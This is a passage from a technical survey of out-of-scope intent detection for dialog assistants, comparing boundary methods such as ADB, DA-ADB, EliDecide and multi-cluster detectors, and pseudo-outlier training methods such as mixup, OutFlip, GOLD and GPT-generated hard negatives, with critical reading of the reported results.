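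Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, ran LOF with and without this loss, using those settings. On CLINC150, the margin loss changed OOS F1 by less than half a point. With a quarter of the classes known, it raised OOS F1 from 72.6% to 77.0% on BANKING77 and from 7.1% to 36.9% on StackOverflow. With three quarters of BANKING77's intents known, it lowered OOS F1 from 54.2% to 50.6%. The results may be mixed because the loss arranges embeddings by angle, while LOF normally measures straight-line distance.

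Contrastive training compares utterances with each other instead of with weight vectors. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the supervised version minimizes

$$L = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|P_i|} \sum_{p \in P_i} \log \frac{e^{z_i \cdot z_p / \tau}}{\sum_{a \neq i} e^{z_i \cdot z_a / \tau}}$$

Here *P<sub>i</sub>* contains the other utterances in the batch with the same intent as utterance *i*, and *τ* is a temperature. The loss falls as utterances with the same intent move together and those with different intents move apart. KNN-CL, which Zhou, Liu and Qiu published in 2022, pulls an utterance towards only some of its nearest neighbours within the intent, then detects outliers with LOF. Its loss should suit intents with several common phrasings, because it doesn't force all the phrasings into one round cluster.

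The gains from contrastive training are modest. *Ellipsoid-Based Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Classification* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fits boundaries on contrastively trained embeddings. Replacing the contrastive training with softmax training lowered macro F1 on CLINC150 by 0.5 to 1.3 points. *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect for a different contrastive loss, 2.4 to 2.8 points with a quarter of the classes known.

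### Adaptive decision boundaries

A distance still needs a cut-off. The adaptive decision boundary (ADB) method of Zhang, Xu and Lin learns a separate one for each intent, using only known intents. It first trains a BERT classifier with the ordinary softmax loss. It then fixes the embeddings, computes each intent's centroid and surrounds it with a ball of radius Δ<sub>*k*</sub>. To keep the radius positive, training adjusts an unrestricted number and passes it through the softplus function:

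$$\Delta_k = \log\left(1 + e^{\hat\Delta_k}\right)$$

Each adjustable number starts as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, so a typical radius starts at about 0.69. Write *d<sub>i</sub>* for the distance from training utterance *i* to the centroid of its own intent *y<sub>i</sub>*. The boundary loss is

$$L_b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \delta_i (d_i - \Delta_{y_i}) + (1 - \delta_i)(\Delta_{y_i} - d_i) \right]$$

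where *δ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the utterance lies outside its ball and 0 if it lies inside. Zhang, Xu and Lin describe the first term as the empirical risk, which pushes the ball outwards to take in more known utterances. They describe the second as the open space risk, which pulls it inwards.

At test time, ADB rejects a request that lies outside every ball. Otherwise it assigns the request to the intent with the nearest centroid. The boundaries add only one learned parameter per intent, the radius, and checking a request against them takes one distance calculation per intent.

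### What the boundary loss minimizes

The bracket in the boundary loss is always the positive difference between the distance and the radius, so the loss simplifies to

$$L_b = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| d_i - \Delta_{y_i} \right|$$

The median minimizes a mean absolute difference, so the best radius for an intent is the median distance of its training utterances from the centroid. The gradient that Zhang, Xu and Lin derive is consistent with this, since it is proportional to the number of utterances inside the ball minus the number outside, and is zero when the two are equal.

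Suppose an intent has five training utterances at distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. The loss is 2.4 with a radius of 2, 2.2 with a radius of 3, and 2.4 with a radius of 4. The best radius is 3, which leaves two of the five utterances outside. Moving the farthest one from 10 to 1,000 would not change the radius. The loss also contains no information about where OOS requests lie, so the "balance" between the two risks always falls at the median training distance.

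A detector at this optimum would reject about half of all in-scope requests. With 50% recall on the known intents, F1 cannot exceed 66.7%, even if every accepted request gets the right label. But ADB's published F1 on known intents is 86.3% on BANKING77 when three quarters of the intents are known. That score requires an average recall of at least 76%, so the balls must be much larger than they would be at the optimum.

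Early stopping alone is unlikely to be the explanation. Zhang, Xu and Lin describe balls that start small and expand until they contain "most of the known intents", so stopping partway would leave the balls too small. However, the radii could overshoot the median, and because the validation data contain only known intents, choosing the version with the best validation score would favour large balls. A re-implementation on AI Studio, a Chinese machine-learning site, keeps the model with the best validation macro F1, but its settings don't show whether this applies to the radii.

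Overlapping balls probably don't account for the gap, although the rule above does let a request outside its own intent's ball reach the right intent if it falls inside a neighbouring ball but is closer to its own centroid. The 2022 paper by Zhang, Xu and colleagues describes a stricter rule, which checks only the ball around the nearest centroid, and reports almost the same known F1 for ADB, 86.4%.

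A third possible explanation is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout was on while the radii were learned, it would have added noise to the embeddings and lengthened the measured distances. The resulting balls would hold more than half the utterances once dropout was off. Neither paper describes the code in enough detail to settle the question.

Later experiments show roughly how large the balls are in practice. Zou and colleagues set each radius to enclose a chosen share of an intent's training utterances instead of learning it. The table compares the macro F1 (%) of these fixed balls and ADB on CLINC150.

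| Boundary | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around 80% of training utterances | 72.3 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| Ball around 95% | 82.2 | 83.2 | 84.9 |
| Ball around 100% | 80.1 | 86.6 | 89.3 |
| ADB | 79.2 | 85.8 | 88.8 |

ADB scores within a point of fixed balls that hold every training utterance, and far above those that hold 80%. The comparison isn't exact, because the fixed balls used contrastively trained embeddings and ADB used ordinary ones. Liu, Li and colleagues found similar evidence when they rescaled ADB's balls at test time. On their embeddings, shrinking the radii by 5% worked best, whereas balls with radii at the median distance should have needed to grow.

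A team that built ADB from its description and minimized the published loss exactly would get a detector that rejects half of all in-scope requests. It is also unclear what the learning contributes, since setting each radius to the distance of the farthest training utterance does about as well on this dataset as the fixed balls. With that simpler rule, however, one mislabelled utterance can make a ball much too large.

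### How ADB compares with other detectors

In the original experiments, ADB had the highest OOS F1 in all nine combinations of dataset and share of known classes. With a quarter of the classes known, it led DeepUnk by 4.5 points on CLINC150, 14.1 on BANKING77 and 41.6 on StackOverflow. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the methods on a common software platform for the 2022 paper, and the table shows the resulting OOS F1 in per cent. DA-ADB is their own extension of ADB.

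| Dataset and share of classes known | Softmax threshold | DOC | LOF | DeepUnk | ADB | DA-ADB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 59.3 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 93.2 |
| CLINC150, 75% | 63.9 | 83.9 | 82.8 | 82.7 | 84.9 | 86.0 |
| BANKING77, 25% | 39.4 | 76.6 | 72.6 | 77.0 | 85.1 | 86.6 |
| BANKING77, 75% | 46.1 | 63.5 | 54.2 | 50.6 | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| StackOverflow, 25% | 11.7 | 62.5 | 7.1 | 36.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
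| StackOverflow, 75% | 37.9 | 65.3 | 5.2 | 34.4 | 74.1 | 74.6 |

ADB still outperforms the older methods in the rerun, but often by a smaller margin. With a quarter of the intents known, its lead over DOC shrank from 9.9 points in the original paper to 1.6 in the rerun on CLINC150, and from 23.1 to 8.4 on BANKING77. Most of the change came from higher scores for DOC, while ADB's scores barely changed, so the original comparison overstated ADB's advantage.

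On CLINC150, plain LOF does about as well as the learned boundaries. With a quarter of the intents known, it scored 0.4 points below ADB, and its difference from DA-ADB was not statistically significant. In the same setting, Zou and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 83.8% for LOF and 79.2% for ADB, though contrastive training probably helped LOF. LOF was 0.8 points behind ADB with half the intents known and 2.6 points behind with three quarters known.

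However, LOF needs a well-chosen cut-off. Its "contamination" setting is the share of the training data to treat as outliers. When Zou and colleagues raised this share from 5% to 30%, LOF's macro F1 fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

ADB's advantage is clearest on StackOverflow, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of technical question titles. But when a quarter or half of the classes are known, ADB's F1 on known classes is higher on StackOverflow than on BANKING77 in the same experiment, so the titles can't be hard for every method. Another possible reason is that only 5 of the 20 classes are known in the 25% setting. Fei and Liu had seen the same problem with newsgroups, where training on a few widely separated classes did little to tighten the classifier's boundaries.

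A detector that computed Mahalanobis distance at each layer of BERT and passed the results to a one-class classifier did badly in these experiments. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, its OOS F1 of 85.7% was comparable to ADB's but slightly below the score for rejecting everything, and its F1 on the known intents was only 44.8%. These results provide little evidence of how well Mahalanobis distance would work with a sensible cut-off for each intent.

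### Better embeddings and better-fitting shapes

DA-ADB keeps ADB's balls but changes how the encoder learns. For each training utterance, it compares the distance to the nearest centroid, *d*<sub>1</sub>, with the distance to the second nearest, *d*<sub>2</sub>, and multiplies the embedding by

$$\gamma = e^{d_2 - d_1}$$

An utterance with distances of 1 and 3 gets a factor of 7.4, while one between two intents, with distances of 1 and 1.1, gets a factor of only 1.1. DA-ADB then compresses the embedding's length *ℓ* to *ℓ*²/(1 + *ℓ*²) before comparing its direction with each intent's weight vector. If both embeddings started with length 1, they would end with lengths of 0.98 and 0.55. The second therefore gets lower scores and a larger loss, so it has more influence on training.

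Averaged over the three proportions of known intents, this raised OOS F1 by 2.0 points on BANKING77, 1.2 on CLINC150 and 1.1 on StackOverflow. With 75% of the intents known, it lowered F1 on the known intents by about half a point on both BANKING77 and CLINC150. The radii may be slightly too tight in that setting, since enlarging them by 25% improved the results on BANKING77.

Liu, Li and colleagues objected that ADB sets each intent's radius independently of the other intents. Their method, CLAB, adds randomly chosen utterances from the other intents to the boundary loss. A ball shrinks if such an utterance lies inside it or just outside, and grows if it lies far away. With a quarter of the classes known, combining this loss with contrastive training beat ADB's macro F1 by 4.1 to 5.2 points across the three datasets.

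The rerun by Zou and colleagues did not reproduce those gains. With a quarter of the classes known, CLAB scored below ADB on all three datasets, by 0.4 points on BANKING77 and 6.6 on StackOverflow. In the other settings, it scored 0.6 to 2.1 points above ADB. Two of ADB's developers, Zhang and Xu, co-authored the rerun, and they had more experience with their own method than with competing methods.

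Results for KNN-CL vary even more. Zou and colleagues report a macro F1 of 77.5% on StackOverflow with a quarter of the classes known. For the same method and setting, the scores in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* work out to about 37%. This 40-point gap is far larger than the gains reported for most new methods.

Zou and colleagues' own method, EliDecide, replaces each ball with an ellipsoid, because an intent's embeddings may spread widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. A ball must then either cut off known utterances at the ends or take in empty space at the sides. The method accepts a request if

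$$\lVert A_k (z - c_k) \rVert \leq \Delta_k$$

for its nearest centroid. The matrix *A<sub>k</sub>* sets the directions and lengths of the ellipsoid's axes, and Δ<sub>*k*</sub> is now simply the mean distance of the training utterances from the centroid. This is close to giving each intent its own Mahalanobis distance, but training learns the matrix instead of computing it from a covariance. It pushes the surface out towards known utterances and in from artificial OOS examples made by mixing the embeddings of different intents.

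EliDecide's average macro F1 was 1.9 points above DA-ADB's on BANKING77, 2.5 on CLINC150 and 0.7 on StackOverflow. Comparing the ellipsoids with fixed balls isolates the effect of the shape somewhat better. On CLINC150, even the best ball size for each share of known intents scored 0.9 to 1.9 points below the ellipsoids. But some of that difference may come from the artificial examples, which the fixed balls did not use.

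The extra flexibility takes much more memory, because each matrix has 589,824 entries where ADB has one radius. For 150 intents, that is 88 million numbers, not many fewer than the number of parameters in BERT. When Zou and colleagues replaced BERT with a larger encoder, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, macro F1 on BANKING77 with a quarter of the intents known fell from 77.8% to 73.8%.

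### Several centres for one intent

A single ellipsoid still fits badly if an intent forms separate clumps. For example, customers may report a lost card by saying they can't find it or by asking the bank to block it. If these requests form two clumps, their average could lie in the empty space between them. *Multi-Granularity Open Intent Classification via Adaptive Granular-Ball Decision Boundary* (2025) argues that real intents often don't form one compact sphere, and encloses each intent in several balls of different sizes. However, in the rerun by Zou and colleagues, this method scored below ADB in all nine settings, by as much as 17 points on CLINC150.

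The multi-cluster method of July 2026 is simpler. A small encoder called MiniLM, with 22 million parameters and no further training, turns each utterance into 384 numbers. K-means clustering, which groups points around a chosen number of centres, then splits each intent into two clusters. The distance to a centre *c* is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between features:

$$d(z, c) = \sqrt{\sum_j \frac{(z_j - c_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2 + \epsilon}}$$

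where *σ<sub>j</sub>*² is the variance of feature *j* within the cluster and *ϵ* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each cluster's radius is the mean distance of its training utterances plus *λ* standard deviations. The detector accepts a request that falls within the radius of at least one cluster. Accepted requests go to a second model, which picks a subject area, and then to a third, which picks the intent.

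The table sets its F1 scores beside those it lists for DA-ADB, in per cent.

| Dataset and share of classes known | OOS F1: DA-ADB | OOS F1: multi-cluster | Known F1: DA-ADB | Known F1: multi-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, 25% | 93.2 | 95.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| CLINC150, 75% | 86.0 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 66.3 |
| BANKING77, 25% | 86.6 | 94.0 | 73.1 | 75.8 |
| BANKING77, 75% | 69.4 | 86.5 | 85.9 | 70.3 |
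| StackOverflow, 25% | 92.7 | 94.5 | 80.9 | 73.6 |
| StackOverflow, 75% | 74.6 | 75.6 | 87.7 | 80.2 |

OOS F1 rises in all nine settings tested, by 17 points in one, but F1 on the known intents falls in eight. The paper attributes this drop to the models that choose the intent and suggests replacing them. The radii are probably also responsible, because no later model can recover a request that the detector has already rejected. On CLINC150, *λ* is 0.5, which puts each radius half a standard deviation above the mean distance. If the distances in a cluster followed a normal distribution, that radius would leave out about 31% of the cluster's training utterances.

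The gain in OOS F1 is also less certain than it looks. The multi-cluster paper's figures for DA-ADB match those that Zhang, Xu and colleagues published in 2022, except for one that is two points lower, even though the paper splits the data differently. The two methods were therefore probably not tested on the same requests. The multi-cluster method also used OOS examples to choose *λ*, while DA-ADB's training and validation data contained only known intents.

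The experiments also do not isolate the effect of using several centres per intent. The ablations remove the detector or swap its encoder, but none gives each intent a single centre while keeping everything else the same. The improvement could therefore come from the encoder, the variance-weighted distance or the choice of *λ*.

The method saves computation on rejected requests, which need only the 22-million-parameter encoder and a comparison with two centres per intent. Accepted requests also pass through two models based on a 135-million-parameter network. Developers can update the boundaries for a new intent by embedding its examples and clustering them, without retraining the encoder.

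## Training with real and synthetic outliers

ADB and most of the other boundary methods learn from known intents alone, so nothing in their training shows where OOS requests lie. A classifier can also learn from examples of what it should reject. Developers rarely have many real OOS requests before launch, so researchers often train on artificial examples, called pseudo-outliers, instead.

### Two ways to use an outlier

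Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, keeps the *K* known intents as the only classes and trains the classifier to be unsure about outliers. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, used this form of the loss:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[H(p(\tilde{x}))\right]$$

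The first term is the cross-entropy on known utterances. The second lowers the loss when the entropy *H* on outliers is high, and entropy is highest when all *K* intents are equally likely. The constant *α*, which Zheng and colleagues set to 1, weights this second term. The surfboard question's probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.27, while the maximum for three intents is 1.10. If the question were a training outlier, training would push its probabilities towards one third each, and a threshold of 0.5 would then reject it.

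The alternative is to add a class for "none of these", as in the *oos-train* experiments of Larson and colleagues, so that the classifier can reject a request without a threshold. Zheng and colleagues object that suitable examples are hard to collect, that too many irrelevant ones unbalance the training data, and that no sample covers everything users might ask. The first and third objections also apply to outlier exposure. The second distinguishes the two methods, because outlier exposure averages its two loss terms separately, so doubling the number of outliers leaves their total weight unchanged. With an extra class, all the examples usually go into one average, so adding outliers makes the classifier more inclined to reject requests.

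### Unrelated text and mixtures

The easiest outliers to obtain are sentences that people wrote for another purpose. For example, a bank assistant could train on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, such as one about the date of a medieval battle. In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) drew on about half a million sentences from SQuAD and from Yelp and IMDB reviews, and assigned them to an extra class.

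They also made outliers by mixing the embeddings of two utterances with different intents:

$$h^{\text{oos}} = \theta h_\beta + (1 - \theta) h_\alpha$$

where *θ* is a random number between 0 and 1. With *θ* at 0.5, "what's my balance" and "I've lost my card" give a point halfway between their embeddings. No actual sentence need correspond to that point. Each training batch had about four mixtures for every known utterance and every unrelated sentence.

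The table shows the OOS F1 on CLINC150, in per cent, with each kind of outlier alone and with both.

| Share of intents known | Unrelated text | Mixtures | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9 | 87.8 | 92.4 |
| 50% | 28.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 |
| 75% | 48.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 |

Mixtures account for most of the improvement, and unrelated text adds another 5 or 6 points. The choice of unrelated text hardly matters, since overall accuracy changed by less than one point when Zhan and colleagues replaced the original text with banking queries or programming questions.

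Real and synthetic outliers may complement each other because they cover different regions of the embedding space. A mixture lies on the straight line between two known embeddings, so it always falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every point. The hull includes the gaps between intents, so a mixture may fall outside each intent's own region. Mixtures therefore give the classifier examples from those gaps but none from outside the hull, where unrelated sentences may lie.

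### Outliers that resemble requests

Zheng and colleagues generated whole sentences as outliers. Their system trains an autoencoder, which compresses an utterance into a vector and then reconstructs the utterance from it. A generator turns random noise into similar vectors, while a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other makes the generated vectors more likely to decode into something like a real request. To steer the generator away from known intents, its loss also rises when a separate classifier clearly matches a decoded sentence to one of them. The generated outliers include "Please obtain French" and "How can make my phone get".

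Choi, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *OutFlip*, changed one word of a real request. They adapted HotFlip, an attack that swaps a word for a similar one so that the meaning stays the same but the classifier's answer changes. OutFlip looks for the reverse, a swap that changes the meaning but leaves the answer alone:

1. It finds the word whose removal most lowers the score of the correct intent, and skips the utterance if that word is not among the intent's five most common key words.
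2. It ranks the vocabulary by how little each replacement should raise the classifier's loss, keeps the top 1%, and drops words too similar to the original.
3. It picks one of the remaining words at random, and keeps the new sentence as an OOS example if the classifier still predicts the original intent.

In ATIS, a dataset of flight enquiries, this changed "fare" to "airplane" in a question about the cheapest round-trip fare from Orlando to Kansas City.

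With a quarter of the seven SNIPS intents known, three rounds of OutFlip raised the macro F1 of one softmax-threshold detector from 34.2% to 78.0%. This gain exaggerates the benefit of OutFlip because the original detector never rejected anything. At most two intents were known, and with two intents the top probability can't fall below the threshold of 0.5. A fairer measure is the gain for a detector that used LOF, which rose from 61.5% to 81.0%. On a Korean dataset with three quarters of the intents known, OutFlip made all six detectors worse, by 2.0 to 4.9 points. Choi and colleagues suspect this is because OutFlip uses word vectors to judge similarity, and the Korean vectors are less accurate than the English ones.

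Chen and Yu's method, GOLD, starts from real OOS examples equal in number to 1% of the in-scope training data. For each one, it finds similar sentences in another dataset and swaps them in for one of the user's turns in the conversation. For example, "Do you know if it will rain on Friday?" retrieves "Will it rain that day?". GOLD keeps a new conversation if at least two of three existing detectors label it OOS.

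On the STAR dialogues, GOLD reached an AUROC of 86.8%, against 80.0% for the best existing detector. Part of that gain must come from the real examples, which the other detectors did not train on. GOLD used about 220 real examples and their variations, and it fell well short of the 98.7% reached by a model trained on all 1,248 real OOS examples in STAR's training set. Careful matching added little, since randomly chosen sentences gave 85.3%.

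### Requests written by a language model

In *Generating Hard-Negative Out-of-Scope Data with ChatGPT for Intent Classification*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) used GPT-3.5 turbo to write hard negatives, which are OOS requests that share the vocabulary of a known intent. For each intent in five datasets, they found the five most frequent words, leaving out function words and very short words. They gave the model the intent's name and five real examples, then asked for questions that contained two of the frequent words but had nothing to do with the intent. When the prompt required one word, the questions looked less like real requests. When it required three or more, the model often left one out or wrote a request that was in scope.

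The model then checked each question against the intent it was supposed to avoid, and afterwards against the dataset's full list of intents. The researchers reviewed the remaining questions by hand.

| Dataset | Generated | Removed by first check | Removed by second check | Removed by hand | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 6,000 | 1,558 | 2,164 | 12 | 2,266 |
| BANKING77 | 1,440 | 271 | 427 | 8 | 734 |
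| ATIS | 640 | 182 | 232 | 6 | 220 |
| SNIPS | 280 | 80 | 105 | 5 | 90 |
| HWU64 | 2,720 | 817 | 1,465 | 16 | 422 |
| Total | 11,080 | 2,908 | 4,393 | 47 | 3,732 |

One surviving question, "how do i find and locate a lost pet", targets an intent for finding a phone. Another, "can i track my sent documents", targets BANKING77's card-arrival intent.

Li and colleagues trained BERT only on known intents and scored requests by their top softmax probability. They compared the hard negatives with "general" OOS requests, which were CLINC150's OOS test queries minus any that another dataset supported. In-scope requests are the positive class. All figures are percentages, with general OOS first and hard negatives second.

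| Dataset | AUROC | AUPR | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8 / 91.4 | 98.2 / 91.4 | 12.1 / 32.6 |
| BANKING77 | 96.4 / 81.0 | 95.9 / 82.6 | 20.5 / 63.9 |
| ATIS | 96.4 / 95.3 | 97.2 / 98.9 | 17.9 / 24.5 |
| SNIPS | 95.6 / 86.4 | 98.2 / 99.3 | 22.3 / 40.0 |
| HWU64 | 92.1 / 91.7 | 97.1 / 98.8 | 39.2 / 46.2 |

The hard negatives are harder to detect on every dataset by AUROC and FPR@95, but the size of the effect varies. On BANKING77, FPR@95 triples, while on HWU64, AUROC barely changes. AUPR rises on three datasets, probably because they have few hard negatives, which makes high precision on in-scope requests easy to achieve. Two other encoders, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, gave similar results.

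### When a pseudo-outlier is a valid request

Any of these methods can label a supported request as OOS, which trains the classifier to reject something it should accept. Li and colleagues discarded two thirds of their generated questions, most of them because the model classified them as matching another intent on the list. Choi and colleagues checked 200 of OutFlip's ATIS sentences and found that 14 were not properly OOS. One was the "airplane" question, which asks for flights, and ATIS has an intent for that.

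Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Soft Labels for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection*, found a much higher rate for ODIST, which creates outliers by replacing phrases in known requests. Annotators read 1,000 of these outliers and judged that up to 39% still carried a known intent. In one, ODIST had changed only the amount in a request to transfer money from checking to savings.

Annotators can't read a mixture of embeddings, so Lang and colleagues plotted some in two dimensions. On CLINC150, BANKING77 and StackOverflow, some mixtures fell inside the clusters of known intents. Reducing 768 dimensions to two distorts distances, so the plots can't show how often this happens. The formula still makes some overlap likely. Suppose two intents have centres 10 units apart and each fills a ball of radius 2. A mixture of two utterances, one at each centre, then lands inside one of the balls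 whenever *θ* is below 0.2 or above 0.8, which is 40% of the time. A mixture could also land in a third intent between the two.

Zhan and colleagues found that accuracy on BANKING77 dropped sharply when they raised the number of mixtures per batch from 400 to 5,000. They suspected that some mixtures fell within known classes. Their method updates the encoder during training, which may reduce the overlap by tightening the clusters.

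Training on wrongly labelled outliers can do serious damage, but it doesn't always. Zheng and colleagues used unlabelled requests directly as outliers, even though many were in scope. On data from Samsung's Bixby assistant, AUROC fell from 72.7% to 33.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. On CLINC150, where 98% of the unlabelled requests were in scope, AUROC rose from 92.9% to 93.5%, although accuracy on the known intents fell by nearly three points.

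Filtering is one remedy. Without GOLD's vote, a score on STAR fell from 38.9% to 24.9%, in an experiment that took its sentences from Quora, some of which overlap with topics STAR supports. (Chen and Yu label this score AUROC, but the values fit their AUPR results.)

Lang and colleagues instead keep doubtful outliers and soften their labels. If *l*(*x*) is the original label of an outlier, with all its weight on OOS, the new label is

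$$\tilde{l}(x) = \alpha\, l(x) + (1-\alpha)\sum_j a_j\, l(x_j)$$

The sum runs over the known utterances and pseudo-outliers. The weights *a<sub>j</sub>* add up to 1 and are largest for the examples most similar to *x*. Lang and colleagues set *α* to 0.11, so the neighbours largely determine the label. If 60% of the weight falls on transfer requests, 10% on balance requests and 30% on other outliers, the new label is 53% transfer, 9% balance and 38% OOS. Two classification layers share the encoder, and each learns from these labels blended with a little of the other's predictions.

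With mixtures as the outliers, this raised OOS F1 by 1.0 to 7.0 points in all nine combinations of dataset and share of known classes. With phrase replacement, the method that produced the 39%, it lowered OOS F1 in two of the nine. Correcting wrong labels can't fully explain the gains, because OOS F1 also rose by 0.5 to 7.2 points with unrelated text, which should rarely contain a valid request. Lang and colleagues suggest that soft labels also keep the detector from becoming overconfident. On CLINC150, removing the similarity-based labels but keeping the two classification layers lowered scores by only 0.7 to 1.3 points.

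Soft labels also have a drawback, because similar requests can have different intents. "I want to cancel my account" may lie close to many requests to cancel a card. If it were used as a training outlier, its label would mostly favour the card intent, which would weaken one of the most important examples for training a detector.

### DETER and DROID

In *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification*, Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues (2024) used both of Zhan and colleagues' outlier types to train a system called DETER. It passes each utterance through two encoders, Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and one trained to reconstruct damaged sentences, and joins the results into a vector of 1,280 numbers. Supervised training adjusts only 1.5 million parameters, compared with 125 million in the earlier method. DETER worked best with about 500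 SQuAD questions and 500 mixtures, far fewer than the roughly 100,000 SQuAD entries they say the earlier method used.

DETER also rejects any prediction with a probability below 0.7, although the extra class was supposed to make a threshold unnecessary. Zawbaa and colleagues report F1 gains of up to 16% on known intents and 24% on OOS requests for BANKING77, and up to 13% and 5% for the other two datasets. *DROID*, from October 2025, extends the system by mixing embeddings after they have passed through trainable layers and limiting outliers to 20–40% of each batch. Its abstract gives gains of 6–15% on known intents and 8–20% on OOS requests, while its introduction gives DETER's maximum figures of 16% and 24%.

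These gains combine the effects of the outliers, the two encoders and the threshold. Zhan and colleagues vary only the outliers in their ablation, so it is better evidence of how much text outliers and mixtures each contribute.

The test sets also make the gains hard to interpret. Both evaluations add CLINC150's 1,200 OOS queries to the test set of every dataset. With a quarter of BANKING77's intents known, this raises the OOS share from 75% to 82%, so rejecting every query would give an OOS F1 of 90.3% instead of 85.9%. Most of the added queries have nothing to do with banking, so they should be easier to reject than queries from the hidden banking intents. Zawbaa and colleagues write that "unselected intents" served as OOS examples in training and validation. If these were the hidden test intents, DETER had an advantage over methods that never saw them.

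*DROID* avoids that problem by choosing its threshold from in-scope validation requests alone. It usually searches for the threshold with the highest accuracy on known intents. Taken literally, this search has a flaw: no threshold above zero could score better than zero, because raising the threshold can only turn correct answers into rejections. *DROID* also describes an alternative that avoids this flaw by setting a target share of in-scope requests to accept.

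### OOS requests unlike the training outliers

Users will make requests unlike any produced by a generator, so it matters whether training on one kind of outlier helps detect another. Li and colleagues tested this by adding general OOS requests, hard negatives or both to BERT's training data as an extra class. They used 80% of each set for training and the rest for testing. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with general OOS first and hard negatives second.

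| Dataset | No OOS training data | General OOS added | Hard negatives added | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8 / 91.4 | 98.9 / 91.6 | 98.1 / 98.8 | 98.4 / 99.0 |
| BANKING77 | 96.4 / 81.0 | 99.7 / 87.4 | 98.9 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 99.2 |
| ATIS | 96.4 / 95.3 | 99.8 / 97.4 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| SNIPS | 95.6 / 86.4 | 99.9 / 91.9 | 96.8 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.3 |
| HWU64 | 92.1 / 91.7 | 96.5 / 92.7 | 92.4 / 98.5 | 96.1 / 98.6 |

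The gains from training on one type of outlier carry over only partly to the other. On average, training on hard negatives raised AUROC for detecting hard negatives by 10.1 points, while training on general OOS requests raised it by 3.0. Training on hard negatives improved detection of general OOS requests by 1.7 points, about half the gain from training on general examples. On HWU64, that improvement was only 0.3 points.

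The near-perfect scores on hard negatives are weaker evidence than they appear to be. GPT-3.5 generated the training and test questions from the same prompts, with four questions for each pair of words, so the two sets could contain near-duplicates. The known requests came from other sources, so BERT may also have learned to recognize GPT-3.5's style. These objections apply less to the smaller gains on general OOS requests, which people wrote.

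Zheng and colleagues found a similar gap with Bixby. They hid 310 of its 1,310 intents and trained the classifier to sort the remaining requests into 67 broad domains, so the hidden requests closely resembled supported ones. They also collected 1,200 chit-chat and nonsense messages from user logs. The table gives AUROC in per cent for classifiers trained with different outliers.

| Training outliers | CLINC150 OOS | Bixby, hidden intents | Bixby, chit-chat |
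|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 72.7 | 88.4 |
| Known requests with random word changes | 94.0 | 73.2 | 96.3 |
| Adversarial generator | 95.4 | 73.8 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial generator, also trained on unlabelled requests | 95.8 | 75.9 | 98.6 |

Zheng and colleagues designed the generator to imitate real requests, yet it helped mainly with chit-chat and hardly at all with the hidden intents. Random word changes gave most of the same gain on chit-chat. Training the generator on unlabelled requests from the user logs added two points on the hidden intents, whereas performance collapsed when those requests were used directly as outliers.

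Outliers can also be too different from in-scope requests to help. When Chen and Yu took GOLD's sentences from a medical question dataset instead of Quora, the score on STAR fell from 38.9% to 27.2%. They concluded that the most useful examples are near the border between in-scope and OOS requests, which is also where a generator is most likely to produce a valid request by mistake.

Zhan and colleagues' main experiments also test transfer, since none of their training outliers came from the hidden intents. They did not compare their method with ADB, but Lang and colleagues list results for both. On CLINC150, Zhan and colleagues' method has an OOS F1 0.5 to 2.4 points higher than ADB's. On BANKING77 and StackOverflow, ADB scores 4.4 to 16.0 points higher in every setting, although it uses no outliers.

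## Why requests close to known intents are missed

Most detectors do worse on near OOS requests than on far ones, but many benchmarks contain few near ones. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of CLINC150's OOS queries and found only four about banking and none about credit cards. If that sample is typical, a bank assistant could accept every near OOS request in the set and still have an OOS recall of 96% by rejecting all the others.

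### Measuring the gap

To test near and far out-of-scope (OOS) requests separately, Zhang and colleagues took the banking and credit-card domains of CLINC150, each with 15 intents. In each domain they hid five intents that closely resembled some of the other ten. For example, they hid questions about when a bill is due but kept questions about its balance. They also made BANKING77-OOS by hiding 27 randomly chosen intents from BANKING77. Requests with hidden intents served as near OOS requests, and CLINC150's original OOS queries served as far ones.

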